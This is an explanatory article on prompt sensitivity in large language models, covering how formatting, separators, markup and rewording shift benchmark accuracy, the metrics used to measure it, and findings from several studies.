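# Prompt sensitivity in large language models: how formatting, ordering, rewording and adversarial edits change the answers

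## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a large language model's answers, or in its test scores, when the prompt changes but the task does not. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which is called the prompt. Two people who want the same thing rarely type the same prompt. If they get different answers, one of them may get a worse answer only because of how they wrote the prompt, and a researcher who tried only one of the two prompts has measured the model's performance on that prompt rather than its overall ability at the task.

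Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 which American actor and comedian played Newman in the sitcom *Seinfeld* and also stars in *The Exes*, and it correctly answered Wayne Knight. When they reworded the question slightly, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star".

A changed answer counts as a fault only if the edit is meaning-preserving, meaning it changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to find it. This is hard to guarantee. In another pair from the same paper, a question about where the Blue and White Niles meet changes from "At which city" to "At which geographical location". The expected answer is Khartoum, but after the change, a reply that names no city is arguably acceptable.

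Researchers use both language models and people to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, kept a paraphrase only if a language model judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a second model found that each version implied the other. Human annotators then agreed with 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had a person check some 5,000 machine-written rewordings of instructions, and discarded 10% of those for one benchmark and about 16% for another. This hardly changed how the models ranked, which suggests that a modest share of bad paraphrases does not seriously distort a comparison between models.

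### The parts of a prompt

The prompt below extends a small example from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), an early study of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has long since been replaced. The task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. The top two lines were added so that the prompt has all the usual parts.

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.
Options: Positive, Negative

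Input: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative

Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive

Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

| Part | In the example | An edit that preserves meaning | An edit that changes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Top line | "Classify each review as positive or negative." | "Decide whether each review mentions the acting." |
| Answer options | Positive, Negative | Listing Negative first | Adding Neutral |
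| Few-shot examples | The two solved reviews | Putting "Beautiful film" first | Marking "Beautiful film" as Negative |
| Format | Colons, line breaks, capitals | Writing "INPUT -" for "Input:" throughout | Running reviews and labels together with nothing between them |
| Question | "Amazing." | The typo "Amazng." | "Amazingly dull." |

The template is the fixed text and layout that remain when "Amazing." is replaced with a blank, where a tester inserts each question in turn. The format is the non-verbal part of the template. A perturbation is any change made to a prompt to test the model, and an adversarial edit is a perturbation found by searching for one that makes the model fail.

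Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write the assembly as a formula. With an instruction $I$, solved cases $D_1,\dots,D_n$, the open question $D_{n+1}$, a format $p$ and a spacer $c$, the prompt is

$$I\;c\;p(D_1)\;c\;\cdots\;c\;p(D_n)\;c\;p(D_{n+1}).$$

They count two formats as equivalent only if both have the same structure and field names, so the formats can differ only in separators, spaces, casing and numbering. If a new format renumbers the answer options, the instruction must change to match, or it would refer to options that no longer exist.

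Replacing the two solved reviews with two other correctly solved ones is harder to classify, because the right answer for "Amazing" stays the same but the model now has different evidence about what the labels mean. Sclar and colleagues held the examples and their order fixed for this reason. Benchmarks also separate the parts of a prompt more neatly than people do. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that real requests usually mix the instruction with the details of the case, so a study that rewords only the instruction covers part of what users vary.

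### From prompt to answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt should give the same reply each time. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, replies to the same prompt vary from run to run, and this variation is called sampling noise.

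The model uses every token in the same calculation, whether it is a formatting colon or a word in the review, so any token can shift the result. Order matters too, because models of this type process text from left to right. Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why the order of examples can have an effect.

Few-shot prompting means placing solved cases before the question, as the film prompt does with two. Zero-shot prompting leaves them out. The solved cases are only part of the text that the model continues, and they do not change its parameters.

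Instruction tuning does alter the parameters. After the initial training on raw text, developers train the model further on tasks phrased as requests, paired with good responses. As Sadrieh (2026) explains in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a template turns a raw input and label into an instruction $x$ and an expected response $y$. Training lowers the average of a loss $\ell$ over a batch of $B$ such pairs:

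$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=\frac{\ell(x_1,y_1)+\dots+\ell(x_B,y_B)}{B}.$$

The loss $\ell$, called the cross-entropy, is small when the model assigns high probability to the tokens of the expected response. Using several templates per dataset, rather than one, shows the model the same case in many wordings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the big tuning collections already contain a wide range of templates, so one would not expect tuned models to be highly sensitive to the prompt.

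### Three ways of scoring an answer

Measuring a change in accuracy requires deciding which answers are right. This is difficult because the same correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the "Key Problem" of the field in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

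Probability ranking avoids it by not reading any reply at all. The tester compares the probabilities of the allowed answers and takes the highest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\,\in\,\text{options}}P(y\mid\text{prompt}).$$

In the film example, the method compares only the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative", so it picks one of them even if the model gave its highest probability to "Great". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human preferences, this kind of scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while matching the generated text is standard after post-training. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities, which this scoring requires.

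String matching scores a model's written reply by applying fixed rules to the text. One rule that Sclar and colleagues used accepts a reply if it begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in case, spacing and line breaks. If the expected answer is "positive", this rule accepts "Positive, because the reviewer is delighted" but rejects "The review is positive". A new template that shifts the model from the first phrasing to the second will therefore lower its measured accuracy, even though the model still classifies the review as positive.

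A model judge is a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct. Hua and colleagues gave theirs the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked whether the response matched the answer in meaning, so "The review is positive" would pass. Model judges also make mistakes, and Biderman and colleagues cite many studies that document them. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity in earlier studies to probability ranking and rigid matching, but other researchers dispute this.

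### Measures built on accuracy

Suppose a tester runs each of $N$ questions through all $n$ templates. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under template $j$, and 0 if not. Accuracy under template $j$ is $A_j=\frac1N\sum_i s_{ij}$.

The best-known measure, which Sclar and colleagues introduced, is the spread:

$$\text{spread}=\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j.$$

The spread has the advantage of being in percentage points. However, it depends only on the best and worst templates, and it can only grow as a tester tries more templates, so a spread from ten templates is not comparable with one from five hundred. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task for their main comparison and therefore describe those results as lower bounds. Their search program, FormatSpread, estimates the extremes without running every format on every question.

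Hua and colleagues instead report the standard deviation of $A_1,\dots,A_n$, which uses all the templates. If eleven templates give 80% and one gives 20%, the spread is 60 points and the standard deviation is about 17. The standard deviation is the better description for someone who must pick a template without knowing how each performs, but the spread is better for someone who has picked the bad one.

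Cao and colleagues also publish standard deviations, but they compute one for each question over its eleven wordings and then average over questions. This is a different quantity, and it can be large even when the standard deviation of $A_j$ is zero.

Then there is the question of whether a template changes which model looks best. Hua and colleagues rank $K$ models under each template and compute Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. If model $k$ moves by $d_k$ places from one template to the other, the correlation is

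$$\rho=1-\frac{6}{K^3-K}\sum_k d_k^2.$$

The figure they report is the average over all pairs. Mizrahi and colleagues treat the templates as $n$ judges and use Kendall's $W$,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-\bar R)^2}{n^2(K^3-K)},$$

where $R_k$ is the sum of model $k$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the mean of those sums. It equals 1 if every template produces the same order and approaches 0 as agreement vanishes. Cao and colleagues use the same statistic the other way round, with models as judges and prompts as the things ranked, so a low $W$ in their paper means that models disagree about which prompts are good.

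A rank correlation does not measure how much scores change. Biderman and colleagues tested five pretrained models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two common prompt styles. The first leaves out the answer options and the second lists them with letters, so the styles differ in content as well as format. Switching from the first to the second raised Mixtral-8x7B from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%. Only the bottom two models swapped places, however, so $\rho$ works out to 0.9. Conversely, when several models score nearly the same, a shift of half a point can reorder them.

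All of these measures start from averages over a dataset, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Four questions and three prompts are enough to illustrate this.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Lowest score on the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
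| Highest score on the question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every prompt gets 75%. The spread is zero and so is the standard deviation across templates. But the model answers only one question correctly whatever the prompt, and it answers every question correctly under some prompt. The bottom rows of the table are the per-question worst case and best case:

$$\text{worst}=\frac1N\sum_i\min_j s_{ij},\qquad \text{best}=\frac1N\sum_i\max_j s_{ij}.$$

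One paper could report that this model has no prompt sensitivity and another that its accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, without either being wrong. Papers that appear to disagree about how sensitive models are may have reported different measures.

The per-question worst case can never exceed the accuracy of the worst template, because it takes the lowest score on each question, whichever template produced it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark from the GPT-3 period, defined robustness as worst-case performance over altered versions of each test item. Cao and colleagues built their benchmark RobustAlpacaEval around this idea, and Faghih and colleagues call the per-question worst and best cases reliable and maximum capability.

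Worst-case and best-case scores need careful interpretation because the gap between them grows with the number of prompts, even if wording has no systematic effect. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each of ten wordings gets all ten right only 35% of the time. A model that guesses at random among four options on each of ten wordings would reach a best case of 94%, so a high best case is not in itself evidence of hidden knowledge. Guessing is less of a problem for Faghih and colleagues than for most, since their questions call for free-form answers that are hard to get right by luck.

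Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, make the same argument against dataset averages and offer a measure that depends less on extremes. Their PromptSensiScore takes every pair of prompts for a question, averages the absolute difference in score, and then averages over questions:

$$\text{PSS}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<j'}|s_{ij}-s_{ij'}|.$$

With right-or-wrong scoring, this is the chance that the model answers the question correctly under one of two randomly chosen prompts and incorrectly under the other. In the table, it is two thirds for Questions 2, 3 and 4 and zero for Question 1, which averages to a PSS of 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust if its PSS is below 0.1. They tried twelve prompts on eight models and four datasets. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was steady on a set of common-sense questions but was the most sensitive model on competition mathematics,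 so results from one dataset are a poor basis for calling a model sensitive or robust. A model that fails every question under every prompt gets a PSS of 0, the best possible value.

Real models can behave like the one in the table. Faghih and colleagues compared thirteen models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on original questions and on paraphrases. Their most striking case is the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and with a majority vote over the wordings, but the vote and the original answer received different labels on 23% of questions.

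That figure slightly overstates the parallel. Answers in this dataset were labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a mismatch. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 0.0% on another dataset before and after paraphrasing but still showed a 9% mismatch, which almost certainly came from such switches. GPT-4.1 provides a clearer case on school mathematics problems, where the vote changed its accuracy by only 0.4 points, yet for 15% of questions its answers to the different wordings received more than one label. Sadrieh likewise found, across four smaller models, that a single template is rarely the best or the worst on every example, and argues for measuring variance for each example.

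### Measures built on answers and probabilities

Scoring answers only as right or wrong can miss prompt sensitivity, because it treats all wrong answers as the same. A model that gives ten different wrong answers to ten versions of a question is sensitive to the prompt, but it scores zero on all ten, just like a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

The simplest remedy is output consistency, the share of questions on which the model's prediction is identical under all templates. It needs no answer key. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) judges a newer measure against it on 50 open models. The newer measure compares the joint effects of groups of input words under two templates. Output consistency scores each question as all or nothing, however, so one different answer among twelve lowers the score as much as twelve different answers.

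Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a graded version for classification tasks. For question $i$, let $\bar p_i(c)$ be the average probability of class $c$ over all rewordings of the prompt (they used 30). Sensitivity is the entropy of that distribution, divided by its maximum for $C$ classes:

$$S_i=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p_i(c)\ln\bar p_i(c).$$

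It is 0 if the model always picks the same class with certainty and 1 if its picks are spread evenly over all classes. Suppose the four questions in the table are film reviews with two possible labels. Question 1 has a sensitivity of 0 and the others 0.92 each, for an average of 0.69. Like output consistency, this measure requires no answer key, so it suits a developer with many inputs but few labelled examples. However, because it doesn't check whether answers are correct, a model that answers "Positive" to everything gets the best score, 0.

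Their companion measure, which they call consistency, does need labels. It compares two questions $i$ and $i'$ that belong to the same true class:

$$1-\tfrac12\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\bar p_i(c)-\bar p_{i'}(c)\right|.$$

The idea is that a model with high consistency makes similar mistakes throughout a class, so a better prompt might fix them all, whereas low consistency suggests that the fault lies with the model. Low sensitivity does not guarantee high consistency. On research abstracts in seven subject classes, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a sensitivity of 0.04 and a consistency of 0.48. Its labels barely depended on the prompt's wording, but it often gave different labels to abstracts of the same class. Errica and colleagues caution that when sensitivity is close to zero, consistency mostly reflects how hard the task is.

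Averaging over prompts also hides which prompt caused a problem, which is what someone repairing a prompt most wants to know. In the table, if all four reviews are positive, Questions 2 and 3 have identical averaged distributions and so a consistency of 1, even though the problem comes from Prompt 2 in Question 2 and from Prompt 1 in Question 3.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, go below the level of answers altogether. They take $n$ equivalent prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, collect the model's responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and ask how much the probability of each response changes when another of the prompts stands in front of it:

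$$\psi=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_b|}\left|\ln\frac{P(y_b\mid x_a)}{P(y_b\mid x_b)}\right|.$$

Dividing by $|y_b|$, the number of tokens in the response, keeps long responses from dominating. The index for a dataset, POSIX, is the average of $\psi$ over its questions. Two versions of the film prompt might both draw the one-token answer "Positive", with probability 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Accuracy, PSS and output consistency would show no difference, but POSIX would be $\ln(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41.

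Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index to rise with the number of different responses, how evenly they occur, how far they differ in meaning, and how much the model's confidence in a single response varies. Because the index combines all four in one number, a high value is hard to interpret. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that it can also rise when two responses differ only in wording. The index does not measure correctness, and it requires token probabilities, so it cannot be used with many commercial models.

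On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, POSIX for Llama-2-7B was 1.12 when the template changed, 0.16 when the question was paraphrased and 0.08 when spelling errors were added. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing gave the highest value for six of the eight models tested, so the kind of edit that matters most depends on the task.

The choice of measure can affect conclusions about whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. Zhuo and colleagues report that larger models are more robust by PSS, though three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes scored about the same in their own data. Chatterjee and colleagues find that more parameters do not reliably lower POSIX. Both findings could well hold for a larger model that gives the right answer under every prompt but whose confidence in that answer varies between prompts.

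## Spaces, separators, casing and markup

Formatting is the cleanest way to test prompt sensitivity, because changing "Passage:" to "PASSAGE -" leaves every word of the task in place. If accuracy changes, the cause can't be a change in meaning. Sclar and colleagues measured these effects with FormatSpread, their program for finding a model's best and worst formats.

### How FormatSpread builds and searches formats

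FormatSpread divides a prompt into fields. The format `Passage: {} || Answer: {}` has two, and the braces show where the text of each case goes. The program keeps the descriptors, "Passage" and "Answer", and varies only what surrounds them, using values that people commonly use in prompts.

| Part | Position | Some of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | Between a descriptor and its text | Colon, double colon, dash, line break |
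| Space | Between one field and the next | Comma, line break, two vertical bars |
| Casing | The descriptor itself | As written, Title Case, UPPER CASE, lower case |
| Numbering | Labels of list items | 1, A, a, I, i |
| Wrapper | Around each label | (A), [A], A., A) |
| Gap | Between a descriptor and a label, as in "Option A" | None, one space, two spaces, tab |

A grammar, or set of rules for combining these parts, defines the valid formats. Equivalent formats must share the same field names, since even a close synonym could alter the task slightly. "Passage" may therefore become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Further rules exclude layouts that people would rarely write. For example, if the original prompt has the same separator after "Passage" and "Answer", the program must change both together.

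FormatSpread limits computation by testing a random sample of formats with a fixed number of model calls. It uses half the calls to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. Both searches use Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding the best of many options when each trial gives only partial information.

Suppose that the model has so far answered $S_i$ of $N_i$ questions correctly in format $i$. The program describes the format's likely accuracy with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as results accumulate. Each round has three steps:

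1. For every format, draw a random value $\theta_i\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha_i+S_i,\;\beta_i+N_i-S_i)$.
2. Run the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. Add the results to that format's $S_i$ and $N_i$.

A format with few results has a wide curve, so the draw from it is sometimes high and the format gets another batch. High draws are rare for a format with many wrong answers, and the program soon stops testing it. The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set the starting guess to the accuracy of the task's original format. This guess carries little weight, counting for as much as ten questions if the original accuracy is 50%. To find the worst format, the program keeps all the earlier results and picks the lowest draw in each round instead of the highest.

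With 320 formats and 51,200 model calls, this procedure came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within four points, and upper confidence bound sampling, another common search method, came within 11.

### Typical and extreme effects

Sclar and colleagues chose 53 classification tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice, from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now obsolete. In the main comparison, each prompt contained one or five few-shot examples, and they scored the answers by probability ranking.

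With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting and at least 9 in every Falcon setting. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B.

Later papers often quote the 76 points, but this is the largest gap between the best and worst formats across all the tasks and settings. The median gap is a much better guide to what a change of format usually does. It is still a gap between the best and worst of ten formats, so two formats picked at random will usually differ by less.

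Testing more formats can only widen the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. They ran 500 formats on Llama-2-7B and found a median standard deviation of about 4 points. If accuracies followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, the expected spread would be about 12 points with 10 formats and 23 points with 320.

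Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for the two most expensive models and used one few-shot example in the Llama-2-70B prompts, so the results for these two models are hard to compare with the 7.5-point median.

| Spread over 320 formats, in points | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Lower limit of the top quarter of tasks | 29.2 | 14.8 |
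| Largest | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The scoring also differed, because GPT-3.5 did not expose all its probabilities. Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether its replies began with the expected answer. That method usually makes a model look more sensitive, and for the open models it gave median spreads of 12 to 28 points with only ten formats. GPT-3.5's median of 6.4 points therefore probably reflects greater robustness, although the choice of format could still make a difference of more than 50 points on at least one task.

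Part of the larger spread under this scoring comes from replies that match none of the allowed answers. Sclar and colleagues measured how often each model gave any valid answer, right or wrong, and correlated this with its accuracy across tasks and formats. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the smaller Llama-2 models and above 0.93 for Falcon. For Falcon in particular, formats with low accuracy were mostly ones in which the model failed to give a valid answer.

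### The effect of a single edit

In the most striking example, the task was to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they concerned: gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with the format `passage:{} answer:{}`, each field on its own line, and 82.6% when spaces replaced the two colons (`passage {} answer {}`).

The version with colons scored below the 25% that random guessing among four labels would give, so it must have pushed the model towards wrong labels. One way to score so low is to give nearly every passage the same rare label.

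Which format scored higher depended on the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues scored the same pair by the beginning of the reply, the version with colons got 61.2% and the version without got 33.2%. The pair therefore doesn't show that colons are harmful.

Most edits had a much smaller effect. For each of the 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 single changes, such as a new separator or different spacing. When they scored answers by probability ranking, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more, compared with 24% when they checked the beginning of the reply.

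They then looked for general rules about which edits help, using 500 formats on each of 31 tasks with Llama-2-7B. Separators and numbering had the clearest effects. On 43% of tasks, the middle halves of the accuracy ranges for at least two separators did not overlap. The same was true for numbering on 45% of tasks, for casing on 3%, and for wrappers and gaps on none.

Casing can still matter in a particular prompt. On one task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. But the benefit depends on the task and the rest of the format, so advice such as "write field names in lower case" has little value.

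Sclar and colleagues tested whether a format can be improved step by step, by keeping each edit that helps. They took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. If the three accuracies were unrelated, this would happen a third of the time, because two of the six possible orders run steadily up or down. If each edit had its own independent effect, as likely to help as to hurt, it would happen half the time. The observed rates were 32.4% on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others, close to the rate expected if the accuracies were unrelated.

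A good format's neighbours seem to be no better than formats picked at random, which is why FormatSpread samples widely instead of making gradual improvements. The test probably overstates the disorder somewhat. Many edits have small effects, and because Sclar and colleagues used 250 questions per format, a difference of a point or two can depend on which questions were sampled.

Although the effects on accuracy are hard to predict, a prompt's format is easy to detect from the model's internal state. Just before Llama-2-7B generates its first token, its last layer holds a list of 4,096 numbers computed from the whole prompt. Sclar and colleagues reduced each list to the 100 combinations of numbers that varied most, then trained a classifier to tell which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed.

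When they kept only two combinations, the formats tended to be easier to tell apart on tasks with a larger accuracy spread. The correlation was moderate, at 0.42 with one few-shot example and 0.56 with five. Format therefore changes the model's internal state systematically, but the correlation does not explain why a given format does well or badly.

### A good format for one model may be a bad one for another

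Sclar and colleagues found that which of two formats works better for one model is a weak guide to which works better for another. The same format was better for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in 57% of pairs, and for both Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B in 56%, when chance would give 50%. Even for the original and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B, the figure was only 61%. Testers therefore can't count on finding one format that is best for every model and using it for all comparisons.

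Changing the prompt format can reverse a comparison between models. When either Llama-2-70B or Llama-2-13B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in a different format 14.1% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one of the formats could have found either model significantly better, depending on the format chosen.

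Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, studied the same problem in 21 models on four classification tasks: film reviews, news topics, encyclopaedia categories and question types. They built templates from a phrase introducing the input, a phrase introducing the label, a separator between the two and a separator between examples. This gave 216 templates for film reviews and 168 for each of the other tasks. The label phrase could be "sentiment: {}" or "It was {}.", so the templates differ in wording as well as format.

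Standard deviations reached 35% of the average score even for the largest models. Templates alone account for only part of this variation, because the scores came from ten templates for each of three sets of few-shot examples, and the choice of examples also affects accuracy.

Their test of whether templates transfer avoids this problem, because all the models saw the same two examples. For each of 19 models without instruction tuning, Voronov and colleagues found the best ten of 30 templates. They then compared the sets $A$ and $B$ for each pair of models:

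$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two random sets of ten templates would share three or four, for an overlap of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models had an overlap above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. Models from the same family, with the same architecture and training data, often disagreed too.

The parts of a good template did not transfer either. The label phrase "It was {}." was among the best for Llama 2 70B and among the worst for Falcon 40B. Falcon 40B's best template contained "sentiment: {}", even though that phrase was one of the model's worst on average. A tester therefore can't build a reliable template by choosing the best-performing parts one at a time.

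Voronov and colleagues argue that this makes many comparisons between prompting methods unreliable, since researchers test new methods on templates they choose themselves. One such method, Z-ICL, creates artificial examples by finding texts similar to the question and giving them random labels. Using Z-ICL with its original template, the model GPT-J scored 86% on film reviews, but it averaged 61% over ten random templates.

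The original template did not always score much higher than the alternatives. With the same method, GPT-NeoX dropped only from 83% to 80%. When Voronov and colleagues used another method for choosing examples with LLaMA-7B, it averaged 87% on random templates, compared with 81% on its original template. Published gains may therefore be too large or too small, and testing a single template doesn't show which.

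They also tested two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With four examples, both averaged 91% on film reviews, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 points. A bad combination of template and examples still lowered their scores a lot.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Many developers also choose a format for the whole prompt. They can write it as ordinary paragraphs, in Markdown with headings and bullet points, or in a data format such as JSON or YAML, where each part has a named field. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared these four formats on OpenAI models from 2023.

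The table shows the best and worst formats for three of them. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the finance task is to list the people, organisations and places in a document. The scores in the last row measure similarity to a reference translation, and the others are the percentage correct.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 73.9 |
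| HumanEval | JSON 59.8, plain text 40.2 | Plain text 76.2, JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6, plain text 82.9 |
| Finance | Plain text 37.2, YAML 24.6 | YAML 53.2, plain text 47.2 | YAML 53.8, plain text 49.4 |
| Java to C# translation | JSON 78.4, plain text 66.5 | Markdown 74.2, plain text 67.2 | Markdown 77.0, plain text 68.2 |

On MMLU, the best format for GPT-3.5 was the worst for both GPT-4 models. On the finance task, YAML went from worst to best. He and colleagues measured how much the best formats overlapped between each pair of models. The overlap was often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but above 0.7 between two versions of GPT-3.5 that differed mainly in context length. A prompt carefully formatted for one model may therefore need retesting when the provider releases the next.

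GPT-4 Turbo was the least sensitive of the models. Its average deviation from its own mean score was below 3.6% on every benchmark, while GPT-3.5's ranged from 3.5% to 17.6%. He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust. But OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and GPT-4 Turbo was also trained more recently, so size may not be the reason.

GPT-4 scored 22% on HumanEval with the JSON prompt. He and colleagues read the replies and found that the model had usually explained its reasoning and then stopped without writing the program. The format affected whether the model finished the task, and the score doesn't show how good the missing programs would have been.

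In their abstract, He and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's performance on code translation varies by up to 40% with the prompt's format. However, the largest gap between formats in their detailed results for that task is about 12 points, or 18% of the lower score. GPT-3.5's gap is much larger on HumanEval, where it writes new code.

Their comparison also changed more than the markup. In the sample prompts for the finance task, the plain-text, Markdown and JSON versions include an instruction on what to write if a document contains no names. The YAML version leaves out this instruction and an example of the answer format. These omissions may have contributed to GPT-3.5's poor result with YAML, though both GPT-4 models did best with it.

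### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models by changing only the character that separates few-shot examples. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The table gives the spread in points for four instruction-tuned models.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
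|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The abstract gives the variation on MMLU as "±23%", but that figure is the full difference between the best and worst results. The larger Llama model was less sensitive than the smaller one on two tasks and more sensitive on the third.

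The spread can reflect very different patterns of scores. For Gemma on CommonsenseQA, 29 of the 30 characters gave between 79.0% and 81.4%. The question mark gave 65.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the 16.4-point spread. On MMLU, the same model's scores were scattered between 31% and 60%, so almost any change of character could affect the score.

The question mark was also the worst choice for Gemma on the other two tasks and for both Llama models on CommonsenseQA. This edit may not preserve meaning, because a question mark straight after a solved example's answer can look like doubt about the answer. Other characters are more neutral, but they too replace a familiar boundary with a mark that may seem to belong to the text.

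GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@". Excluding the question mark and the colon reduces the spread from 45.6 to 17.6 points, similar to that of the open models. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o differently because its interface did not provide the necessary probabilities. They extracted answers from its replies with a text-matching rule, which they rewrote after the standard rule failed. Some of the 45.6-point spread may come from correct answers that the new rule missed.

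Su and colleagues report that the right character can put any model in first place, but their detailed MMLU results support a weaker claim. Among the three smaller models, Qwen came first with 25 of the characters and Gemma with five. Llama-3.1-8B never came first when all three used the same character, and could win only if the models used different ones.

Su and colleagues also deliberately used a simple setup and did not try to get the best score from each model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that scores poorly with a prompt overall may well be more sensitive to its details, so these spreads are not a good estimate of the spread in a carefully prepared test.

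### Format in models of 2026

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five of the stronger models released since then: Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and two open Qwen models. It compared Markdown, plain text, prose and tables but did not vary separators or casing, so it leaves open whether two colons could still have a large effect on such models.

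One experiment asked each model to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as avoiding certain words or ending with an exact sentence. A program checked every rule. The choice between Markdown and plain text made little difference. In 28 of 30 comparisons, the share of rules followed differed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and the largest difference was 5.1. The number of rules mattered far more. With 10 rules, the models followed all of them in 59–94% of essays, but with 80 they almost never did.

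Moving the rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message often affected compliance more than changing their format did. With 160 rules, the move raised Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

Gemini also had trouble with particular formats. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18.1 points lower when they were written in prose than in plain text, while the other models hardly changed. Eliav examined the affected replies and found that many had no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules. As with GPT-4 and JSON, the format seems to have disrupted the whole reply. An average over the five models would have made this failure look like a small general effect.

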